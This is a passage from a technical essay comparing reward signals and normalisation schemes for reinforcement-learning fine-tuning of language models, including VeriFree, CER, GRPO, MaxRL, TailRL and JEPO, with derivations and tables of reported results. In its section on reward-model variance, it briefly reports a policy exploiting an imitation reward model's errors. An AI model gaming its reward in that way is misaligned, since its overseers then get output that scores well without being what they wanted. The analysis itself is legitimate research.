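The two sides are equal only if $r^2=r$ on every attempt, so the reward must always be 0 or 1. Exact match therefore has the largest possible variance for its average, and a value-equivalent reward that sometimes falls strictly between 0 and 1 has less.

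In the two-trace example, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are equally likely and lead to the reference answer 90% and 20% of the time, the variance is 0.2475 for exact match, 0.1225 for VeriFree and 0.0606 for CER. This order is no accident. The law of total variance splits the variance of any quantity $X$ into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(X\mid Y)\big]+\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[X\mid Y]\big)$$

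Replacing $X$ with its average within each group removes the variance within groups and keeps the variance between them. VeriFree averages the exact-match reward over the answers that could follow a trace, which lowers the variance by 0.125. CER then averages VeriFree's reward over the traces that could have led to an answer, which lowers it by a further 0.062.

The bound no longer holds if a reward can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. In the earlier example, the corrected rewards for an unreliable checker were 1.286 and −0.143. They still average 0.55 here, but their variance is 0.51, more than twice that of exact match.

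### VeriFree's variance theorem

The variance of the reward is different from the variance of the gradient estimate: subtracting a baseline can reduce the second but does not change the first. The theorem of Zhou and colleagues is about the gradient estimate. It compares the two methods on a single attempt, without a baseline. Write $g(s)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi(s\mid q)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a^*\mid s,q)$ for the direction that makes trace $s$ and the reference answer more likely. After trace $s$, exact match gives the update $g(s)$ with probability $P(s)$ and no update otherwise. Its average over answers is $P(s)\,g(s)$, which is VeriFree's update. Applying the law of total variance with the trace as $Y$ gives

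$$\mathrm{Var}(G_{\text{match}})=\mathbb{E}_s\big[P(s)(1-P(s))\,\|g(s)\|^2\big]+\mathrm{Var}(G_{\text{VeriFree}})$$

where $G$ is the update from one attempt and the variance of a vector is the sum over its components. The first term on the right cannot be negative, so VeriFree never has the larger variance. Statisticians call this technique Rao–Blackwellisation: replacing an estimate with its average over some of its randomness.

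Zhou and colleagues need only the sign of the first term, but its size also matters. It is close to zero when the trace almost determines the answer, because $P(s)$ is then near 0 or 1. This is common in mathematics, where a trace often states the result before the model copies it into the answer. The term, and so the gain, is larger when the answer is still uncertain after the model finishes its reasoning.

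The theorem also assumes that only one string is correct. If a checker accepts other wordings, it accepts the answer after trace $s$ with probability greater than $P(s)$, so VeriFree's update is no longer the average of the update based on the checker's reward.

The restriction to one attempt without a baseline matters less. Suppose exact match uses a group of $N$ attempts with leave-one-out baselines. Once the traces are fixed, the policy draws the $N$ answers independently, and averaging attempt $i$'s update over all of them gives

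$$\Big(P(s_i)-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}P(s_j)\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi(s_i\mid q)+P(s_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a^*\mid s_i,q)$$

This is the update that Zhou and colleagues use in training. The law of total variance then applies to the whole group, so the result extends to the practical method. This extension is an addition to their theorem, and it requires both methods to use the baseline. The table shows why, for one attempt in the two-trace example with one parameter for each of the policy's three choices:

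| Reward | Variance of the reward | Squared length of the average update | Variance of the update, no baseline | Variance of the update, baseline of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.2475 | 0.0391 | 0.1670 | 0.0538 |
| VeriFree | 0.1225 | 0.0391 | 0.0841 | 0.0084 |
| CER | 0.0606 | 0.0096 | 0.1265 | 0.0132 |

In this example, VeriFree without a baseline is noisier than exact match with a baseline. When both use a baseline, exact match needs about 6.4 times as many attempts as VeriFree for the same precision. VeriFree's advantage would be smaller for a language model. With the example's two equally likely traces, the baseline removes all the noise from the choice of trace, but a language model has far more possible traces, and most of that noise would remain.

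When Zhou and colleagues removed the baseline from VeriFree on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, final accuracy fell by more than three percentage points.

They also report that an 8-billion-parameter model learned in fewer steps with VeriFree than with a separate verifier model, and they attribute this to lower gradient variance. The comparison cannot establish that lower variance was the cause, because the two runs also had different rewards. The verifier could accept answers worded differently from the reference, and its reward included penalties of 0.5 for a badly formatted answer and up to 0.5 for one whose length differed from the reference's.

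### Why CER's lower variance is not a gain

CER has the lowest reward variance in the table, but this does not make its updates more reliable. With the exact average of 0.55 as the baseline, the advantages under exact match are 0.45 for the right answer and −0.55 for the wrong one. Under CER they are 0.223 and −0.272, both 0.495 times the exact-match values, which is the factor already derived for the expected update. Every CER update therefore points in the same direction as the exact-match update and is 0.495 times as long.

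With a baseline, CER shrinks the average update and its standard deviation by the same factor, so the ratio of signal to noise is the same as for exact match. In the table, the squared average update divided by the variance is 0.73 for both, compared with 4.6 for VeriFree. Roughly doubling CER's learning rate would remove the difference between CER and exact match at this policy. Without a baseline, CER has a lower ratio than exact match (0.08 compared with 0.23), because it also gives wrong answers a reward of 0.278, and the resulting updates cancel only on average.

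Adam, the usual optimiser for this kind of training, rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so it can largely compensate for a factor that all questions share. Neither Adam nor a higher learning rate can correct for factors that differ between questions. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) points out that questions whose rewards hardly vary still contribute almost nothing compared with the others in the batch.

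With more than two answers, CER's advantages are no longer a rescaled copy of the exact-match ones, so signal and noise can change by different amounts. Estimating the scores from $M$ sampled traces also adds noise. When Xiao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model with sixteen traces instead of one, average accuracy rose from 46.4% to 48.7%, and running time rose from 47.0 to 67.4 hours. They attribute the improvement to more accurate scores.

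$M$ also changes the expected update. With $M=1$, the estimate is just $P(s)$ for the one trace. That trace is presumably the attempt's own, because if all sixteen attempts shared one, they would get the same score and the model would learn nothing from it. The average update is then just the first part of VeriFree's update, which trains only the choice of trace. With more traces, the average update moves towards that of exact CER, which also changes the answers. The higher accuracy could come from this change in what the model learns rather than from less noise.

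### Telling failed attempts apart

A graded reward helps when it separates attempts that would all score 0 under exact match. Suppose 10% of traces for a hard question use the right method, and each of these has a 10% chance of leading to the reference answer, while the other traces never do. The success probability is 0.01, so, as before, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no success and give no update under exact match.

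VeriFree gives a reward of 0.1 to every trace with the right method, even if the model would then have written a wrong answer, and 0 to every other trace. About 81% of groups contain both kinds of trace and so give an update, compared with 15% under exact match. Yet the variance of the reward is 0.0009, one-eleventh of the 0.0099 under exact match.

Each VeriFree update is smaller than the rare updates from exact match, but the average update is the same under both. For the log-odds of using the right method, that average is 0.009 per attempt. With the exact average reward as the baseline, the standard deviation is 0.089 under exact match and 0.024 under VeriFree. Exact match would therefore need about fourteen times as many attempts as VeriFree to estimate this part of the gradient equally well.

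Suppose instead that every trace leads to the reference answer 1% of the time. The exact-match reward still has a variance of 0.0099, but all of it comes from randomly sampling the answer. A trace that happens to precede a right answer gets a large positive advantage even though it is no better than the others. VeriFree gives every trace a reward of 0.01, which has no variance, so it trains only the answer, not the choice of trace. This loses no signal because the traces are equally good.

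CER scores answers, so it can separate failed attempts only if their answers differ. If all sixteen attempts end in the same wrong answer, they get the same score, and there is no update even if some traces were much better than others. A group of 13s and 94s on the multiples-of-7 question would produce an update, because those answers had very different scores.

Grading can help only so much, because the variance bound also applies when $p$ is tiny. If a reference answer has 100 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is about 0.00003. A reward between 0 and 1 with that average has a standard deviation of at most about 0.005. Consistent with this, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that training with probability rewards such as VeriFree's flatlined on long answers that no program can check, because the chance of producing the reference answer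 was vanishingly small.

Such small rewards can still differ by a large factor, which is a separate problem. *RLPR* (2025), a method that also rewards the probability of the reference answer, gives an example with three tokens. Their probabilities are 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 in one case, and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 in the other. The products, 0.0063 and 0.0315, differ by a factor of five because of a single token, and the cause may be only a synonym. The method therefore uses the average token probability, which is 0.537 in the first case and 0.550 in the second. This makes the reward steadier, but its expected value is no longer the success probability. Averaging also assumes that the difference was noise, but it was useful information if the first token was unlikely because the trace pointed to another answer.

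### Why low reward variance can slow learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict all this: low reward variance makes training slow. They study training on human preferences, where a reward model scores each output. For a fixed reward $r$, a short calculation shows the main reason. Subtracting the average reward does not change the expected update, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

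$$\big\|\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]\big\|=\big\|\mathbb{E}\big[(r-\mathbb{E}[r])\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi\big]\big\|\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(r)}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi\|^2}$$

If the policy's likely outputs all get nearly the same reward, the expected update must be small.

Razin and colleagues also prove that the gradient cannot grow quickly after a slow start, which rules out fast training in this case. If $V$ is the average reward variance under the initial policy, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$. Dividing the variance by eight therefore doubles this minimum time. The result is only a lower bound, so high variance does not guarantee fast training. It also assumes exact gradients and very small steps, so it does not account for sampling noise.

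In their experiments, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with RLOO, using a strong reward model called ArmoRM as the "true" reward. They compared this with five reward models that they had trained to imitate it, and with a compressed version of the true reward that still ranked every pair of outputs correctly. After putting all the rewards on the same scale, they measured these variances under the initial policy:

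| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Share of the policy's output pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained reward models | 0.314 to 0.630 | 59% to 66% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on an imitation of the true reward could raise it faster than training on the true reward. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. With longer training on an imitation, though, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall, as the policy exploited the imitation's errors.

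The two results are compatible because they concern different parts of the variance. A reward model gives the same output the same score every time, so all the variance in its scores comes from differences between outputs. Compressing the scores shrinks those differences, and the expected update shrinks with them. Under exact match in the two-trace example, the total variance is 0.2475, of which only 0.1225 comes from differences between traces. The other 0.125 comes from randomly sampling the answer after a trace.

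VeriFree removes only the variance that comes from sampling the answer. This randomness is pure noise when evaluating a trace, but exact-match training also relies on it to teach the model which answer to write, because that requires both right and wrong answers after the same trace. VeriFree instead trains the answer through its reference answer term, without sampling it. The expected update is therefore unchanged, and with exact gradients the two methods would follow the same path at the same speed. The inequality for a fixed reward covers only the part of the update that REINFORCE computes, so it does not limit VeriFree's full update.

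CER also removes differences between good and poor traces that end in the same answer, and its detached update does not compensate for this loss. In the two-trace example, this halves the expected update. Razin and colleagues describe this slowdown, but their time bound assumes a fixed reward, so it does not apply directly to scores that change with the policy.

Multiplying the rewards by $c$ multiplies their variance by $c^2$, but Razin and colleagues note that it also amplifies the sampling noise. In their preliminary experiments, scaling did not change the trends. The same argument about noise applies to CER with two answers.

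### Raising the variance on purpose

Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, try a more complex way to increase variance. For each group of outputs, they choose new rewards with the largest possible variance while keeping the same average, staying within the original limits and never reversing the order of two outputs. They prove that the best rewards take at most three values: the upper limit, the lower limit and one value in between.

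With four equally weighted outputs that score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the new rewards are 1, 0.9, 0 and 0. The variance rises from 0.092 to 0.227, close to the bound of 0.249 for an average of 0.475. A purely binary reward would reach the bound, but binary rewards on four equally weighted outputs can't average 0.475. The method thus does the opposite of VeriFree and CER, turning a graded reward into a nearly binary one.

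The extra variance adds no information about the outputs. The adjustment exaggerates the gap between the second and third outputs and removes the one between the third and fourth. Yet in experiments with two reward models and four runs each, the method reached a higher true reward than ordinary GRPO after the same number of steps. GRPO divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation, so their overall spread is the same before and after the adjustment, and larger rewards cannot be the direct cause of the improvement. Only the pattern of the advantages changes, in this example from 1.40, 0.41, −0.58 and −1.24 to 1.10, 0.89, −1.00 and −1.00. The theory about variance does not explain the faster training well.

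### Measured variance and claims of faster training

Papers that propose denser rewards often blame the variance of binary rewards, though they disagree about whether it is too high or too low. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) calculates that the variance of the gradient estimate is proportional to $p(1-p)$ and describes it as extremely high when $p$ is small. This variance is largest at $p$ = 0.5 and shrinks as $p$ approaches 0, but it grows relative to the squared average update. The paper's calculation treats all correct outputs as having the same gradient, which makes the ratio $(1-p)/p$, or 1 at $p$ = 0.5 and 99 at $p$ = 0.01. The proof includes this comparison with the average, but the theorem leaves it out.

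Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026) report the opposite problem in *SEVA*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to judge whether a document supports a claim and to report its evidence and reasoning in a fixed format. With a binary reward for the right verdict, the model made no progress in 350 steps. They argue that this happened because nearly all rewards in a group of eight were the same, so the update vanished.

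Their own figures do not support this for the start of training. The initial success probability was about 0.37, which gives a reward variance of 0.233, close to the maximum of 0.25. Their formula gives 0.27 because it includes an unnecessary factor of 8/7. They also write that five to seven of the eight attempts in a typical group scored 0. Such a group has both successes and failures, with a standard deviation between 0.33 and 0.48, so it gives a good update.

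By step 350, the average standard deviation of rewards within groups had fallen to about 0.05. A mixed group of eight has a standard deviation of at least 0.33, so at most about 15% of groups were still mixed. This serious loss of signal developed during training, so it cannot explain why the model failed to improve at the start.

A graded reward then improved the model, but 70% of its main weight went to format, evidence and reasoning, which the binary reward had not measured. The share of outputs in a valid format rose from 72% to 100%, as one would expect when the reward includes formatting. The improvement shows that the model learned something useful from the new reward, but it doesn't show that low variance had been the obstacle.

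The theory in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) has a related weakness. A binary scheme gives every correct attempt the same reward, so the method gives correct attempts bonuses of different sizes, and the paper proves that their rewards then vary. The stated lower bound on this variance can fail, because the method sets negative bonuses to zero and could therefore give every correct attempt the same bonus. More importantly, positive variance does not show that the bonuses measure the quality of the reasoning, since random bonuses would also make the rewards vary.

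The clearest claim about speed is in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2026), which compares two rewards for making a model forget a topic. The binary reward gives 1 for avoiding every forbidden term, while the graded reward falls exponentially with the number of forbidden terms. The graded reward can favour an output with one forbidden term over an output with five, even if no attempt in the group avoids them all. The paper reports that graded rewards reached similar levels of forgetting up to three times faster.

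By the end of training, after 1,500 steps, the advantage had gone. The table gives averages over twenty topics, with lower scores meaning more forgetting:

| Test | Before training | Binary reward | Exponential reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in the blank | 0.657 | 0.372 | 0.379 |
| Direct questions | 0.539 | 0.365 | 0.382 |
| Adversarial prompts | 0.629 | 0.408 | 0.417 |

The binary reward is slightly ahead on all three tests, but the gaps are much smaller than the standard deviation between topics, which is about 0.2. The graded reward led early and then ended with a similar result, as partial credit for code did. A graded reward can help most while complete successes are rare. Once the model succeeds often enough that most groups contain both successes and failures, the binary reward also provides plenty of signal.

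## Logarithms and group normalisation: when the success probability is rescaled

So far, the goal of training has been to raise the average of $p$ over all questions. Many algorithms actually maximise the average of some increasing function $h(p)$, often as a side effect of a step that designers added to keep updates a steady size. By the chain rule, the update for one question becomes

$$\nabla_\theta h(p)=h'(p)\,\nabla_\theta p$$

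The gradient's direction stays the same, and only the weight $h'(p)$ is new. With many questions, the weights determine which ones the model learns from most. With graded rewards, the same algorithms can also change the direction, so two rewards with the same expected value may train the model differently.

### The function behind each algorithm

Davis and Recht worked out $h$ for three common algorithms with binary rewards. For REINFORCE, it is $p$ itself.

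Rejection sampling discards the wrong outputs and averages the directions $\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid q)$ of the right ones. Among right outputs, $y$ has probability $\pi(y\mid q)/p$, so the average direction is

$$\sum_{y\ \text{right}}\frac{\pi(y\mid q)}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y\mid q)=\frac{\nabla_\theta\,p}{p}=\nabla_\theta\log p$$

An algorithm that keeps sampling until it gets a correct output therefore maximises $\log p$ exactly. One that stops after $N$ attempts and skips the question if they all fail has the weight $(1-(1-p)^N)/p$ instead of $1/p$.

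GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for a binary reward with success probability $p$. The update becomes $\nabla_\theta\,p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$. In practice, GRPO computes the divisor from the group's rewards, so it is $\sqrt{k(N-k)}/N$ when $k$ of $N$ attempts are right. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies this division as the step that changes the objective.

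The table shows the weight that each algorithm gives to a question. The columns for 16 attempts follow from Davis and Recht's formulas for finite groups:

| Success probability | REINFORCE | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, 16 attempts | Rejection sampling, 16 attempts | $\log p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10.1 | 3.7 | 14.9 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 8.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
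| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 10.1 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Small groups considerably weaken the emphasis on hard questions. With 16 attempts, GRPO's weight cannot exceed $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, because the smallest standard deviation of a mixed group is 0.24.

GRPO also gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always answers correctly. Suppose an update raises the success probability on one question from 0.99 to 0.992 and lowers it on another from 0.5 to 0.497. The sum of the two probabilities falls by 0.001, but with 16 attempts per question the GRPO objective still rises, because the first question has almost twice the weight of the second.

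The choice of $h$ can therefore change which policy is best when a model cannot answer every question correctly every time. Suppose one policy succeeds half the time on each of two questions, and a second policy succeeds 95% of the time on one question and 10% on the other. The second policy scores higher under the REINFORCE and GRPO objectives, while the first policy scores higher under $\log p$. If the model can answer both questions correctly every time, doing so is best under all three.

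Other choices of $h$ are easy to construct. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation makes $h$ roughly the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and adding a large constant to GRPO's divisor brings $h$ back towards $p$. Davis and Recht give a recipe for approximating any smooth $h$, but see no reason to prefer any of them to $p$. They compare choosing $h$ to choosing between logistic and hinge loss in classification, where the better option depends on the task.

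Normalisation also interferes with other attempts to adjust the objective. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that tripling all the binary rewards for a question to give it more weight has no effect under GRPO, because the standard deviation also triples. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* notes that the penalty for drifting from the original model has a different effect if the program subtracts it from the reward before normalising.

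### Dividing graded rewards by their standard deviation

The standard deviation of a binary reward depends only on $p$, while that of a graded reward also depends on how the scores spread around their average. In the two-trace example, where traces lead to the reference answer 90% or 20% of the time, all three rewards average 0.55. Their standard deviations are 0.497 for exact match, 0.35 for VeriFree and 0.246 for CER, so GRPO would divide them by different amounts.

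This can change how much each question counts. Suppose questions A and B each have two equally likely traces and a success probability of 0.5. On question A the traces succeed 90% and 10% of the time, and on question B they succeed 55% and 45% of the time. The table gives the expected update to the log-odds of the better trace, assuming large groups:

| Update | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
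| Exact match or VeriFree, not normalised | 0.2 | 0.025 |
| Exact match, normalised | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| VeriFree, normalised | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Always choosing the better trace would add 40 percentage points to the success rate on question A but only 5 on question B. Normalised exact match keeps this 8-to-1 ratio in its updates. Normalised VeriFree weights the two choices equally, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the difference between traces. VeriFree as published does not divide by the standard deviation.

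With three or more reward values, normalisation can even change the direction of the update on a single question. Suppose three possible outputs earn 0, 1 and 3, and the policy produces them with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The average reward is 1.2, so an ordinary update makes the output that earns 1 less likely. But in a group of two attempts, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. The output that earns 1 earns more than the other attempt 40% of the time and less 30% of the time, so the normalised update makes it more likely.

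### Normalised CER with only two answers

When the policy gives only the reference answer $a^*$ or one wrong answer $b$, normalisation has a more welcome effect on CER. Every attempt's score then has the form

$$\rho(b,a^*)+\big[\rho(a^*,a^*)-\rho(b,a^*)\big]\,\mathbb{1}\{a=a^*\}$$

This is the exact-match reward multiplied by one number and shifted by another. Subtracting the group average removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the multiplier. The normalised advantages are therefore identical to those of exact match, provided the right answer has the higher score.

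The same holds for CER scores that the program estimates from the group's own traces. All attempts with the same answer share one estimate, so a group still has at most two scores. The gap between them is the sample variance of $P(s)$ divided by $\bar P(1-\bar P)$, where $\bar P$ is the group's average of $P(s)$. The gap is never negative. It is zero only if all the traces have the same chance of success, in which case CER gives no update but exact match still does. If the gap is tiny, the small constant that programs add to the divisor in group normalisation also matters.

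With two answers, GRPO would therefore remove CER's uneven weighting of questions, which remains in the RLOO version that Xiao and colleagues use. But CER's extra passes through the model would then be unnecessary, because a string comparison gives the same update.

Normalisation does not fix CER when there are more answers. In the earlier example, 14 and 13 have the same CER, and 13 is six times as common. They also have the same normalised advantage, and the success probability still falls when each output has its own parameter.

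### Learning from rare successes with MaxRL

The logarithm is the usual objective in supervised learning, where training maximises the log-probability of the correct output. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, propose the same objective for training with binary rewards and call their method MaxRL. They start from a standard series:

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

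Here $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that $k$ attempts all fail, or one minus pass@k. Taking gradients gives

$$\nabla_\theta\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1k\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term, pass@1. The later terms reward the model for solving a question at least once in several attempts, and they matter most when $p$ is small.

The basic MaxRL update adds up the directions of the right attempts and divides by the number of right attempts $K$, while REINFORCE divides by the number of all attempts $N$. If there is at least one success, this average has the expected value $\nabla_\theta\log p$. At least one success occurs with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, so the expected update is

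$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\,p=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac1k\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k$$

Sampling more attempts therefore changes the objective as well as reducing noise. This is the rejection-sampling rule from the table. Davis and Recht had already derived the same finite-group objective in another form. Tajwar and colleagues add a way to reduce the rule's variance, the interpretation in terms of pass@k, and experiments.

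In practice, MaxRL subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by that same average, skipping groups with no success. A single success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of 15, compared with 1 under RLOO. If four of the 16 succeed, each success gets 3, compared with 0.8 under RLOO. Because groups with no success are skipped, the expected update contains $N-1$ terms of the series instead of $N$.

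The experiments suggest that the extra weight on hard questions can be very useful:

- On ImageNet, an image-classification dataset where the exact log-probability is available, MaxRL with enough attempts closely matched ordinary supervised training. REINFORCE hardly improved from its low initial success rate.
- On a million generated mazes, MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze did better than RLOO with 128.
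- A 360-million-parameter model trained on grade-school mathematics improved more slowly with MaxRL at first. MaxRL overtook GRPO and RLOO after about 30 passes through the data.
- Models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on harder mathematics did at least as well with MaxRL as with GRPO on four benchmarks. At large $k$, MaxRL raised pass@k above the original model's in seven of eight comparisons, while GRPO often lowered it.

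The objective $\log p$ is not right for every purpose. In *RL2ML*, Zheng (2026) studies weights of the form $p^{-\gamma}$, where $\gamma=0$ gives ordinary reinforcement learning and $\gamma=1$ gives maximum likelihood. Zheng argues that the best $\gamma$ depends on how one measures performance and how noisy the updates are. For a single small step of fixed length with exact gradients, $\gamma=0$ raises average accuracy on the training questions at least as fast as any other weighting, because it follows the gradient of that accuracy, which is the steepest direction. The argument for the logarithm depends on longer training, in which a model may first need to make rare successes common.

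Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. They give each question a fixed total reward and divide it among the correct attempts, so if $k$ attempts are correct, each gets a share proportional to $1/k$. With binary rewards, the expected update before clipping is the gradient of an objective with diminishing returns, so improving an already easy question counts for less. They report gains of up to 12.5 percentage points on AMC23 and 10 on AIME, but these tests have only 40 and 30 problems, so the largest gains amount to about five and three problems.

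### Extending MaxRL to continuous rewards

MaxRL needs a binary reward. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to continuous rewards by treating every threshold $\tau$ as a separate pass mark. For a reward $r$ between 0 and 1, the expected reward is the average chance of exceeding a randomly chosen threshold. Their method, TailRL, averages the logarithm of that chance instead:

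$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\int_0^1\Pr(r>\tau)\,d\tau,\qquad J_{\text{TailRL}}=\int_0^1\log\Pr(r>\tau)\,d\tau$$

With a binary reward, every threshold has the same chance $p$, so the objective is $\log p$.

In a group of attempts, TailRL splits the credit for each threshold equally among the attempts that exceed it. If three attempts earn 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, all three share the credit for thresholds up to 0.2, the top two share the next 0.3, and the best attempt gets the last 0.4 alone. Their weights are 0.067, 0.217 and 0.617. Ordinary reinforcement learning would weight each attempt by one-third of its reward, giving 0.067, 0.167 and 0.3.

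TailRL's objective combines the expected best reward among $k$ attempts for every $k$. It therefore depends on the whole distribution of rewards, and two rewards with the same expected value can have different TailRL objectives. In the two-trace example, the expected reward of a single attempt is 0.55 under both exact match and VeriFree, but the expected best reward of two attempts is 0.80 under exact match and 0.725 under VeriFree.

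An experiment on making programs faster shows why rare high rewards can matter. Ramasubramanian and colleagues gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model slow C++ programs to rewrite. The reward was 0 for an incorrect program and equal to the speed-up for a correct one, so an exact copy of the input received 1. Before training, 74.4% of outputs were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster.

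With both GRPO and RLOO, the model learned to copy its input. More than 98% of its programs were then correct, but the average reward settled just below 1. With TailRL, fewer programs were correct, but the average reward rose to 2.92. On held-out problems, the best of 1,024 attempts ran on average 7.7 times as fast as the input with TailRL, 0.98 times as fast with GRPO and 0.96 times as fast with RLOO.

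TailRL thus achieved a higher average reward than RLOO, even though RLOO is meant to maximise the average reward. RLOO's failure came from the course of training, since copying was not the best policy for its own objective. Correct programs that were no faster earned above-average reward and were initially about eleven times as common as faster ones. This is probably why they took over first, just as the common wrong answer 13 can crowd out a rare 14 under partial credit. Once the model almost always copies, it seldom produces a faster program to learn from.

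### Taking the logarithm before or after averaging

MaxRL learns about $\log p$ from sampled answers. If the program can compute the trace success probability $P(s)$, it could use $\log P(s)$ as the reward for each trace instead. But this gives a different objective, because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. In the two-trace example,

$$\tfrac12(\log 0.9+\log 0.2)\approx-0.857,\qquad \log 0.55\approx-0.598$$

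*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the gap is a KL divergence between the policy's distribution over traces and the same distribution conditioned on reaching the reference answer. The gap is zero only if every trace has the same chance of success.

The two objectives also put different emphasis on poor traces. Under $\log p$, the expected update to the answer after the poor trace $s_2$ is 1.8 times as large as the update after the good trace $s_1$. Under the average of $\log P(s)$, it is eight times as large, because a trace that makes the reference answer very unlikely has a very negative reward, and a small increase in that answer's probability can raise the reward a lot.

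Tang and colleagues' method, JEPO, reduces the gap by averaging $P(s)$ over a group of traces before taking the logarithm. In the example, the expected value is −0.728 with groups of two and −0.657 with groups of four, and it approaches −0.598 as the group grows. Each trace's advantage is how much it raises the logarithm of the group's average, and a supervised term trains the model on the reference answer. In practice, JEPO also divides the advantages by their standard deviation and limits them to between −1 and 1, so its update is not the exact gradient of this objective.

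On a mathematics dataset where a program can check the answers, JEPO reached about the same test accuracy as reinforcement learning with the checker's rewards. Reinforcement learning did better on the training questions.

### Reference answers that disagree

Tang and colleagues conclude that the same policy maximises $p$ and $\log p$, since both are highest when $p=1$. This holds for one question with one reference answer, but it can fail when the same question appears in the data with different references.

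Suppose 70% of the references for a question are "yes" and 30% are "no", and the policy says "yes" with probability $x$. The expected success probability is

$$0.7x+0.3(1-x)=0.3+0.4x$$

which is highest when the policy always says "yes". The expected log-probability is

$$0.7\log x+0.3\log(1-x)$$

which is highest at $x=0.7$. The logarithm rewards the policy for matching the proportions in the data, because giving a reference answer zero probability has an infinite cost.

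GRPO's $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ has the same best policy as $p$, "always yes", because it treats easy and hard questions equally. With MaxRL's basic update, the best $x$ depends on the number of attempts. It is 1 with two attempts, about 0.80 with four and about 0.70 with 16.

If 70% of the references are "yes", a policy that says "yes" 70% of the time matches the reference 58% of the time when we sample its answers. If we always take its most likely answer, "yes", it matches 70% of the time. A model trained on log-probabilities can therefore look much worse when we sample from it than when we take its most likely answer.

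Under $\log p$, a policy may write traces that firmly conclude "yes" 70% of the time and "no" the rest. The same policy scores negative infinity under the average of $\log P(s)$, because each trace gives one of the references zero probability. The best policy under this average gives "yes" a 70% probability after every trace, so the trace no longer influences the answer.

### Averaging the token probabilities

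The average token probability that *RLPR* uses as its reward avoids both very small products and very negative logarithms:

$$r(s)=\frac{1}{|a^*|}\sum_{t}\pi(a^*_t\mid a^*_{<t},s,q)$$

where $|a^*|$ is the number of tokens and $a^*_{<t}$ are the tokens before the $t$-th. This score can be far from the chance of writing the answer. If four tokens have probabilities of 1, 1, 1 and 0.01, their average is about 0.75, but the answer has a probability of only 0.01. A trace after which every token has a probability of 0.7 gets a lower score, 0.7, although its chance of success is 0.24. The reward can thus prefer the worse of two traces. This happens most easily when one token carries the substance of the answer and the others are predictable, as in a formula with one wrong sign.

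RLPR subtracts the score that the reference answer gets without any reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. It also drops questions whose rewards have a standard deviation below a threshold that follows the recent average. This filter removes cases like question B above, where the traces hardly differ and normalisation would inflate the difference.

### Comparing the rewards on short answers

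Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared these rewards on Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, each with 3 billion parameters. They used two datasets with short, checkable answers (MATH, with about 7,000 training problems, and DeepScaleR, with about 39,000) and two with long answers (Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and NuminaProof, a set of mathematical proofs, with about 50,000 examples each). The short-answer results below come from groups of 32 attempts and average two runs. Greedy success takes the most likely token at each step, while sampled success draws tokens at random from the model's own probabilities:

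| Model and dataset | Measure | Binary | Probability | Mean token probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | Greedy success, % | 42.7 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 43.3 |
| | Sampled success, % | 41.4 | 41.4 | 38.4 | 34.7 |
| | Perplexity | 13.9 | 7.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen, MATH | Greedy success, % | 55.9 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 56.8 |
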